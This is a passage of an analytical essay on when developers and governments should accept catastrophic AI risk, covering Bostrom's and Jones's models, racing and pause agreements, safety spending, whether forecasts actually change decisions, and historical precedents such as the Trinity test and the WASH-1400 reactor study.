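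If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch that kills everyone with probability x lengthens the average life as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%, where 1,400 and 40 are the average years of life left after a successful launch and without one. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. The 97% limit doesn't mean people should accept such a risk when they could wait for a safer launch.

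In the model, 2.5% of people die during each year of delay. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, those people lose an 80% chance of a very long life, so a year's delay does as much harm as adding 2 percentage points of risk (2.5% × 80%). If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the first year also cuts it by 2 points. The harm and benefit nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. At a 50% risk, the first year's work removes 5 points and the delay does harm equal to 1.25 points, so the best delay is more than nine years.

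Bostrom then varies the assumptions one after another. Each row below adds to the row above it.

| What people value | Risk 20%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk 50%, falling by a tenth a year | Risk 50%, falling by a hundredth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years | Wait 29.1 years |
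| Life after the launch twice as much | Launch now | Wait 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra years less in a life that is already long | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years | Wait 4.4 years |

In the last column, discounting later years by 3% changes the answer from launching now to waiting 29 years, because it removes most of the value of living for centuries but little of the loss from dying soon. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the answer is again to launch now. Under the assumptions in the last row, people would launch at risks of about 18%, 21% and 48%.

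The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If 2.5% of people died each year, about 205 million of the 8.2 billion alive today would die in the next year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76%. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of the deaths will come late in that period. With a yearly death rate of 0.76% to 1%, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly nine to eleven years.

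Bostrom's preferred strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it. This depends on safety research speeding up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year after that. If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. In a similar scenario with five years of development still to go, the best plan is to skip those five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

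This is plausible, since faults are easier to find in a machine that exists. But no one knows whether the rapid progress would come, and a developer that had hurried to reach it could not get the skipped years back.

He also adds safety tests, in which a system with a risk of r fails with probability r. Such tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. People are better off with the tests in both scenarios, provided whoever controls the launch acts on a bad result.

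### Jones on growth and extinction

If superintelligence made people rich without making them live longer, the acceptable risk could be far lower. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue AI progress that could cause extinction. The lecture notes *Markus Academy Chad Jones 26 May 2023* (Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023) describe the simplest version of his model, in which a planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises both consumption and the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the well-being from consumption.

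Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction a year, and that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner chooses the number of years T that maximises

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

The answer is 40 years. People would end up about 55 times richer, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way.

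Suppose extra consumption loses its value faster, so that well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being starts at 6, as before, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. The best choice is then about four and a half years of AI, with a risk of about 4%. The danger and the growth rate are the same in both cases, so the choice differs only because of the value placed on being very rich, and experts on AI have no special knowledge of that value.

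Jones also found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates as well. Someone who already has plenty may gain little from more money, but another healthy decade is still worth a lot to her. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends heavily on how much AI would extend life, if at all.

Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added a pause to the model, which makes it more useful for decisions but harder to solve. According to an August 2025 correction, the code for calculating the best pause had stopped at an answer that was only locally best. With the new code, some pause was best in certain cases. As Ord and colleagues warned about safety arguments, a mistake in the calculation can matter more than the probability it produces.

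### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation includes only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, while a delay of a few years would hardly affect them. Suppose someone thinks those generations matter nine times as much, in total, as the long lives of everyone now alive. Extinction is then ten times as bad, but a year's delay does the same harm as before. At a 20% risk, each year of waiting has to cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, instead of 2, to be worthwhile.

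Bostrom cites his earlier work, which found that even very long delays could be best from this point of view if they lowered the risk of extinction. He also summarises a 2021 model by Binder, which weighs the risk from launching superintelligence against the risks that build up while people wait. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait as long as each extra year of safety work reduced the launch risk by more than it added to the risks of waiting.

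Besides objecting to the missing generations, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom replaces people's actual preferences with a sum of healthy years. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and suggests that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

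In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader argues that earlier generations who reasoned as the paper does would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another replies that people do care much more about the living than about distant descendants, citing government budgets and falling birth rates. Bostrom answers that he wants to know what follows from counting only existing people because that view could be one part of a more complicated ethics, but that he doesn't endorse it.

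That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the paper's abstract compares superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal condition without limiting the comparison to people who hold this view. A surgery patient has agreed to the operation, and if it fails, other people live on. Under Bostrom's method, a 20% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 1.6 billion people while the rest survive. Anyone who cares about what humanity leaves behind should think the risk to everyone is much worse.

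Häggström worries that developers will use the paper to justify hurrying. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, described it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), under a headline saying that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

### When rivals keep working

So far the developer has controlled the date. Suppose instead that its model carries a 5% risk today and would carry 3% after a year's work, but that a rival has a 60% chance of releasing an equally powerful model first, at a risk of 6%. To keep the calculation simple, assume that only the first release creates any risk. If the developer waits, the risk is

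0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 6% = 4.8%.

A year's delay now reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2. If the rival's model carried a 7% risk, the delay would raise the total risk to 5.4%.

Competition also changes the losses from delay. If a rival's model does the same work, the public loses little while the company waits, but the company may lose most of its customers. A company that uses its own revenue as B will therefore release sooner than the public would want.

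Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or to the military if the rules exempt it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when the pause ends. Pausing too early might leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are, which would depend on how governments designed the pause.

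In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a developer could limit the danger and still stay ahead. The main figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the last stage of development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. A rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped, so the leader has at most 30 months.

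Gan's limit is a risk of roughly 1% a month. To meet it, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger almost six times. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as this, no plan can both meet the limit and keep the lead.

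In the most promising plan, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety, then carries out the same development it would have done at full speed. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use most of the rest for safety. One version of the plan cuts the risk from 75% to 8%, even at the lowest productivity for which it works, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

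Gan admits that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. The 8% follows from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so it is not independent evidence for them. The model also shows that the break-even rule omits the danger from models already in use. A pause removes the danger of training stronger models while it lasts, but a longer pause gives existing models more time to do harm.

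Developers could avoid losing their lead by all pausing together, but the agreement would become harder to keep over time. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a rival needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins but only 5.7 months after two years of full compliance. The agreement can support a review no later than about month 19 of a planned 36, or between months 25 and 26 with matched safety research. If the parties used the months gained only for more discussion, they would use up most of the time in which a pause was possible.

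A high enough risk of catastrophe could lead countries to pause AI development without an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each weigh the prize for winning against the chance that the winner's system destroys everyone. Above a certain level of risk, which depends on how far ahead one state is, pausing is a self-interested state's best response. The paper uses a 15% risk and justifies it with surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Those surveys show that many researchers are worried, but the 15% figure can't be derived from them. If a government's own advisers put the risk at 1%, its best response in the same model may be to race.

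### How much to spend

Spending on safety avoids some of the problems of delay, because a developer can pay for research without stopping. In a second paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much of its income it should use to make extinction less likely. His rule is

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

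where s is the share of income that goes to safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years as a multiple of yearly consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, which gives a multiple of about 180. With a 1% risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

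In his full model, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. When he varies the inputs at random, the best budget averages more than 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% is worthwhile in most cases. He gives no weight to future generations in these calculations.

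The same equations can be solved for the risks that other experts have stated:

| Chance of extinction within the decade | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 20% | About 46% |

The first and last figures match those of the sceptics and the worried group in the adversarial collaboration, although those groups were forecasting up to 2100 and also counted a lasting collapse of civilisation. Below a risk of about 0.24%, even the first dollar spent brings less than a dollar of benefit. The level of risk matters so much because Jones assumes that a given amount of spending removes a fixed share of the risk rather than a fixed number of percentage points.

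Jones has to guess how much spending would reduce the risk, so he tries values from zero to 99% for the reduction that a year's GDP would achieve. He also compares AI with Covid-19, when the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% risk of death, but admits there is little sense that this was the right amount. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give the exact figure for AI either. His work gives stronger support for a large increase in spending than for the specific figure of 15.8%.

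Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes in general. They think such analysis is a better basis for policy than the interests of future generations, which could justify extreme sacrifices that voters would not accept.

Actual budgets seem to be much smaller. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum post written with help from AI, converts 1% to 8% of US GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, though the upper figure should be about $2.3 trillion. It claims that the gap is more than a thousandfold, which implies that actual spending is below $290 million. Even ten times that would be a hundredth of the lowest amount in Jones's range. But nobody could spend $290 billion well next year, because too few people know how to do the research.

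Developers can also set aside computing power for safety researchers, who need it for their experiments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team, which had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips, according to about six people familiar with its work. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it.

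The promise was also vague. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so its share of the total would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes for a leading developer, the 20% would have been 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two.

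The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat". That August, Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power but had not said how much the work should lower the risk, so even if OpenAI had kept the promise, nobody could have used it to judge whether 20% was enough.

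## How to tell whether a number changed a decision

Suppose a company says it released a model after experts put the annual risk of a deadly epidemic at 0.2%, below its limit of 0.5%. Three questions test whether the estimate really affected the release:

1. Did the company fix its rule before it knew the number?
2. Did it have the number before it made the decision?
3. Would a different number have led to a different choice?

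A company that sets its risk limit after seeing an estimate of 0.2% can pick 0.5% so that the release can go ahead. To rule this out, the company should write down the limit, the rule for combining estimates and the names of the experts before the experts give their estimates, and give a dated copy to someone outside the company.

The real decision may come long before the official one. If a company has announced a launch date and signed up customers by May, an estimate that arrives in June is probably too late to change the decision, even if the board doesn't vote until July.

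The most important question is whether a different number would have changed the choice, and it is also the hardest to answer. A company that planned to launch, got an estimate of 0.2% and launched still used the estimate if it would have stopped at 1%. But the other number has to be one the experts might have given. If they would not have given 60%, a company that would stop only at 60% isn't using the estimate in any practical sense. A different choice could also mean adding a safeguard or launching later, rather than refusing to launch.

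### When the choice comes first

A company can also decide to launch, ask the experts afterwards and quote their answer as its reason. Outsiders can't distinguish this from a decision that depended on the estimate, because they see the same estimate, limit and launch in both cases. The forum question *How open are various decision-makers to actually paying attention to forecasts?* raises the possibility that people would "just make the same decision anyway" and mention forecasts only to justify it.

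A company that has already decided to go ahead can keep asking expert panels until one gives the estimate it wants. If each panel has a 40% chance of giving an estimate below the limit, a company that asks three independent panels has a 78% chance of getting at least one such estimate.

Counting launches doesn't help much either. Suppose a company that follows its estimates would hold back one launch in ten, while a company that ignores them would never hold one back. The first company still has a 35% chance of launching ten times in a row, so ten straight launches are only about three times as likely from a company that ignores its estimates. A launch held back after a high estimate is better evidence, but the company might have wanted to cancel for another reason, such as cost, and used the estimate as an excuse.

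Before seeing the estimate, a board can record what it would do at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. If it writes "launch" each time, it doesn't need the estimate. If it writes "wait" at 5% and then launches after seeing an estimate of 5%, the record will at least show that it changed its mind.

### Experiments with numbers and words

An experimenter can test whether a number changes a choice by giving different people different numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) did this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and a larger group recruited online. Participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or aid to local forces, and rated their support for the action from 1 to 7. Half read the probabilities as numbers, such as 65%, and half read the matching standard phrases, such as "likely".

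| Who answered | Scenarios | Change in support when numbers replaced phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| The same officials | Hostage rescue at 65% | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
| 199 other officials | Hostage rescue at 65% only | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |
| 1,458 people online | All | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |
| The same people online | Hostage rescue at 65% | −0.98 (p < 0.001) |

The experiment found no sign that numbers encourage people to act on a guess by making it look scientific, as many experts worry. Among the 199 officials, numbers also raised support for waiting for more information from 3.14 to 4.11, about half a standard deviation. But the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious comes almost entirely from one scenario. Across all three scenarios, the effect on the 208 officials was close to zero. One possible explanation is that officers who read "likely"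 in the hostage scenario imagined a probability well above 65%.

The probabilities also affected participants' choices. Participants generally opposed an action when the estimates were pessimistic, such as a 50% chance that the hostages were at the site, and supported it when they were optimistic, such as 80%. But the decisions were hypothetical, and a board that reacts to the difference between 50% and 80% may not react to the difference between 0.1% and 1%.

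In a second experiment, participants estimated probabilities themselves. Those who had to use numbers were more overconfident than those who used phrases, especially if they were poor estimators. This overconfidence seems fixable. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

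Readers can misinterpret a probability expressed in words. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan to invade Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Friedman, Baker and colleagues report in *Value of precision* that the general who wrote this expected people to read it as "not too good", but Kennedy read it as favourable.

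*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) found that virtually all the intelligence agencies that adopted a policy on expressing likelihood after the failure over Iraq's weapons chose to standardise their phrases. A 2015 memo from the US Defense Intelligence Agency told analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that scales based on evidence of how readers interpret the phrases were easier to understand than the official ones. But *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), which tested 1,202 people, found that participants' interpretations matched the official scale more closely when they saw a number, alone or beside the phrase, than when they saw only the phrase.

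Standard phrases are especially unsuitable for describing the risk of catastrophe. The scale in the hostage experiment covers 0 to 100% with seven phrases, so an analyst would have to use the same phrase for 0.01% and 1%, although the second risk is a hundred times the first.

A phrase can also sound like advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that phrases conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. A board that reads "low risk", the kind of rating AI developers publish, may therefore take it as a recommendation to go ahead. They also found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability, using numbers helped their credibility if the event happened but hurt it if it didn't. For forecasters of catastrophe, the event will nearly always not happen, so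 an expert who wants people to keep listening has a reason to avoid numbers.

### Small risks and disagreeing experts

People sometimes ignore small risks even when they are told the probability. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) cites a study in which telling homeowners their risk of flooding had virtually no effect on their willingness to buy flood insurance. Medical patients also seem to respond little to the probabilities of risks and benefits. Homeowners and patients are making private choices, often without help, and a board with a written limit and a risk analyst might do better. Still, the studies give a reason not to assume that a board has taken a 0.3% estimate into account just because it received one.

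How leaders treat experts who disagree is also uncertain. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that he was in the compound at 60%, and other analysts put it at 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation", according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), though in other accounts he treated it as a coin toss. He had the numbers before he decided, but if he would have ordered the raid at 40% as well as at 60%, the disagreement made no difference. An experimenter could test whether such disagreement affects decisions by telling some officials that two analysts estimate 40% and 60%, telling others that both estimate 50%, and comparing what they choose.

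### Accurate forecasts that intelligence agencies rarely used

From 2010 to 2020, the US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market to produce forecasts for decision-makers. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date would trade at about $0.60 if the traders together put the probability at 60%. Around 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, using points instead of money, and the forecasts proved more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. Yet a person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market's forecasts.

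The agencies also paid for the tournament in which researchers developed the methods behind superforecasting. The tournament's forecasts were even more accurate, but none of the 25 national security professionals interviewed knew of any attempt to use them in a finished report.

Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because an analyst can cite a forecast that didn't affect her conclusions or be persuaded by one she never mentions. But if the reports that officials read almost never included forecasts, then forecasts probably didn't change many decisions.

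| Obstacle | Interviewees whose answers pointed to it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts, or no office was in charge | 60% |
| Decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to use | 8% |
| The methods were hard to follow | 8% |

The market had no permanent operator. The National Intelligence Council took it over, then returned it to the research agency that had helped set it up, which decided that running a permanent service wasn't its job. Some interviewees thought middle managers feared a written record of their mistakes. One analyst had assumed the market was for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".

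Another interviewee said that most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. This can be a sensible reason to ignore a forecast if both figures are on the same side of the break-even point. The tournaments probably made this problem worse. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, the tournaments' organisers chose questions that were easy to write and settle, which made the questions less relevant to policy.

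The percentages in the table are rough. Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees how to make new forecasting projects last, then sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied. The results therefore show what insiders would fix, which may not be what kept the forecasts out of reports. All the interviewees also already knew the platforms, unlike most officials.

Many interviewees wanted a senior "champion" who would ask to see the forecasts. Sixty percent would also require analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. This requirement would guarantee more citations, but one interviewee warned that analysts would treat it as a formality.

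Britain had more success for a while. In April 2020 its government started Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for "civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies". INFER (2023), a US forecasting programme that worked with it, reports that it had about 2,000 forecasters by February 2023. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, described its success as a sign that the US could change too. The Cabinet Office (2024) was still looking for a company to supply a forecasting platform in August 2024, but Cosmic Bazaar has since ended. *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* (Ingber) reports that its forecasting work may restart. The number of forecasters shows that the tournament was popular with the people who took part, but it isn't evidence that a forecast ever changed a minister's decision.

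*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by a former policy lead at the UK Treasury, explains why a minister might never have seen a probability estimate. Officials would often send back a briefing that contained a bare percentage because it was too technical, and some ministers couldn't read a graph properly. Senior officials often wanted help working out which risks to worry about, and a precise answer to someone else's question doesn't give them that. The essay argues that numbers are most useful for revealing disagreement, such as when two people in the same meeting are 40 percentage points apart. The former policy lead has tried to raise money for training officials and thinks funders spend too much on platforms, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the interviews with American officials support much of it.

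Small trials with willing officials can give too favourable a picture. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes a project whose organisers chose ministries partly because they knew senior officials there who might champion forecasting. That is a good way to start, but a success would be little evidence that forecasting would work in ministries without such officials. Advocates also look for success stories. One of the American interviewees advised them to collect a few examples of forecasts that affected top-level decisions, because these would persuade analysts better than any rigorous study of accuracy.

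### Prediction markets at Google

Prophit, the first of Google's two internal prediction markets, started in 2005 and covered over 60% of the company's quarterly objectives. Schwarz reports in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* that about a fifth of employees placed bets on it in its early years. One objective, to hire a senior executive, had been on the list for six quarters. When the betting implied that Google would very probably miss it again, managers "made some hard decisions" and completed the hire on time.

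This is one of the few reported cases of a forecast changing a decision, and the forecast clearly came before the decision. But there was no rule about what to do if the probability fell, and after six quarters the managers may have been about to act anyway. If the market did cause the hire, the hire also made the forecast look wrong, so someone who judged Prophit only by its accuracy would have counted its most useful forecast as a mistake.

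Schwarz started the second market, Gleangen, in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed a bet by late 2022. He offered forecasts to the teams that decided how many computers and how much power and land to buy for data centres. An error in those decisions could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most managers accepted that the market would improve accuracy, but they cared more about being able to explain and adjust their forecasts, and about who was accountable for them. Earlier, a vice-president at the self-driving car company Waymo had told Schwarz that forecasts of safety measures would help divisions share information, and that the vice-president's own division was trying to restrict that sharing.

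Some of Gleangen's questions were also the wrong ones. In 2022 Schwarz ran a contest on language models, with questions such as whether Google would add them to Gmail by spring 2023. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT and surprised Google's executives. Schwarz concluded that the executives would have cared more about forecasts of what Microsoft and OpenAI would do. Such forecasts also don't threaten any manager inside the company.

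Other Google employees cited in the blog post *Mantic Monday* had also seen no evidence that executives paid much attention to the Gleangen market when making decisions. Schwarz had an incentive to describe his own project as a success, so his account of its failures is fairly credible.

Public forecasting sites have had similar trouble. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), which Schwarz also appears to have written, describes Metaculus, where he was chief technology officer, as having "minimal institutional impact" after more than ten years of well-calibrated forecasts. Organisations didn't adopt its conditional forecasts either. An individual can act on a forecast more easily. Schwarz, who didn't need anyone else's approval, cancelled a trip in February 2020 after Metaculus alerted him to Covid-19, and he would presumably have gone if the forecasts had been reassuring.

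### Funders and AI developers

In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute makes the stronger claim that the institute's work has informed decisions about AI companies' scaling policies. But the institute can't publish many of the details. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a company had its rule before it saw the forecasts, or whether higher numbers would have changed its policy.

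One reader replied that the companies would probably have behaved the same without the institute. Another suspected that the institute had made the policies worse, because superforecasters give such low probabilities of extinction. The chief executive answered that the work was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That reply addresses the complaint about extinction but not whether the forecasts changed anything.

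The institute's clearest public example is a funder's call for better AI benchmarks. The institute's 2022 tournament produced forecasts that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, and it found that progress on these tests explained little of the disagreement about AI's effects. The funder, Coefficient Giving, later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament. The institute says it heard that the tournament had played a part in the decision. A different number could well have changed the choice, because the funder would have had less reason to pay for new tests if forecasters had expected the old ones to stay difficult until 2040. However, these were forecasts of test scores, not of catastrophe, and the evidence comes from the organisation that produced them.

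Anthropic had started an internal prediction market by the summer of 2024. An employee said it had a "focus on decision-makers", which suggests that the company had noticed why earlier markets failed. It is not publicly known whether the market has affected any decision.

fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* suggests involving the people who will decide, because forecasts made without them may have little effect on their thinking. They could propose three options, for example, and have forecasters estimate each one's chance of success. That makes it more likely that the answer will matter, but it also gives the decision-makers an opportunity to include two bad options beside the one they have already chosen.

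### Testing the effect on real decisions

None of these studies randomly varied the risk number that people saw before a real release. The hostage experiment varied the numbers, but the choices weren't real. The reports from agencies and companies describe real choices, but we can't tell from them what would have happened with other numbers.

A developer could run a fairer test by showing the risk estimate to a randomly chosen half of its review committees before they vote, but no company makes enough major releases to get a reliable result. If committees would delay 10% of releases without the estimate and 20% with it, the developer would need about 400 decisions, 200 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hiding a worrying estimate from a committee that was about to release a dangerous model would also be reckless.

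Smaller decisions would be easier to study. A developer that vets hundreds of customers for access to a model's more dangerous abilities could ask each reviewer for a provisional decision, show them the risk estimate, and then ask for a final decision. Every reviewer would see the estimate before making the final decision, and the developer could count how often the decision changed. Some reviewers would change their minds because they had thought about the case twice, so a randomly chosen half should reconsider once before seeing the estimate.

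## Earlier decisions: the first nuclear test, reactors, spaceflight, colliders and virus research

Long before AI, governments and scientists had to decide whether to go ahead with dangerous projects. For several of these projects, enough documents are now public to check where the risk estimates came from and whether anyone acted on them.

### The first nuclear test

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy released would cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Such a reaction can spread only if the burning gas produces energy faster than it loses it. Emil Konopinski and his colleagues calculated that the gas would lose energy faster than it produced it. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their argument convincing. Konopinski's group,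 however, admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed.

The famous figure of three in a million appeared much later, in a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, told her that he would have stopped if the chance of a global catastrophe had been greater than that, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. If Buck's account is right, the bomb project is a rare example of a risk limit governing a decision about the whole world.

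There are good reasons to doubt Compton's figure. Konopinski's analysis contains no probability of catastrophe or any result that someone could use to calculate one, and the written report dates from 1946, a year after the test. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe had already rejected the number in print after another scientist repeated it in 1975. He wrote that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities", according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

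Accounts differ on the figure. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times lower than three in a million. Horgan also quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Germany surrendered two months before the July 1945 test, so Compton was more likely remembering the 1942 discussions about whether to build a bomb.

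Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the number, because he never corrected her. But that would show only what he said in 1959. The calculation itself probably did affect the decision to continue, since it is hard to believe the physicists would have gone ahead if it had shown that the air would burn. They concluded that this couldn't happen, not that it had a 2.9 in a million chance. The remaining risk was that they had made a mistake, and there is no sign that anyone estimated the chance of that.

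### The reactor study that was meant to reassure

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In 1957 it published a study of the worst accident a reactor could have, with alarming results. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some experts refused to give a probability for the study because that would suggest the number could be known. When the commission updated the study in 1965, the consequences looked even worse, so it hired a company to show how unlikely such an accident was. The company put the chance of a catastrophe at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before an accident. The commission didn't believe the numbers and didn't publish the update.

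In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a much larger study of two reactors. His team drew event trees, which start with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. To estimate how often a safety system would fail, the team used fault trees, which combine the failure rates of the system's parts.

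Suppose a system has two pumps and needs only one. If each pump has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that bad maintenance has disabled both, the system will fail about 1 time in 900. An analyst who overlooks the shared cause will underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of 11.

The final report came out in October 1975. It estimated that severe core damage was far more likely than experts had believed, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year instead of 1 in a million, but that most such accidents would harm far fewer people than they had thought. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over as regulator, emphasised the second, reassuring finding. It said in a press release that someone living near a nuclear plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor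 accident.

Critics attacked the report at once. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 1977 that Rasmussen had probably underestimated both the probability and the consequences of accidents. After pressure from Congress, the NRC asked a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The panel praised the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because they had too little data and couldn't quantify shared causes of failure. The panel was harshest about the executive summary, which used "soothing tones" and left out the uncertainty, as the NRC now acknowledges in its own history.

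In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and told Congress in a policy statement that it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable (Hendrie, 1979). NRC staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a decision.

It is hard to find a decision that depended on the overall figure. The NRC had no limit to compare it with. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* noted that the withdrawal came while the Carter administration was trying to approve new plants faster. The figure was mainly useful for persuading the public, so having to disown it damaged the NRC's credibility.

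### How the same study changed reactors

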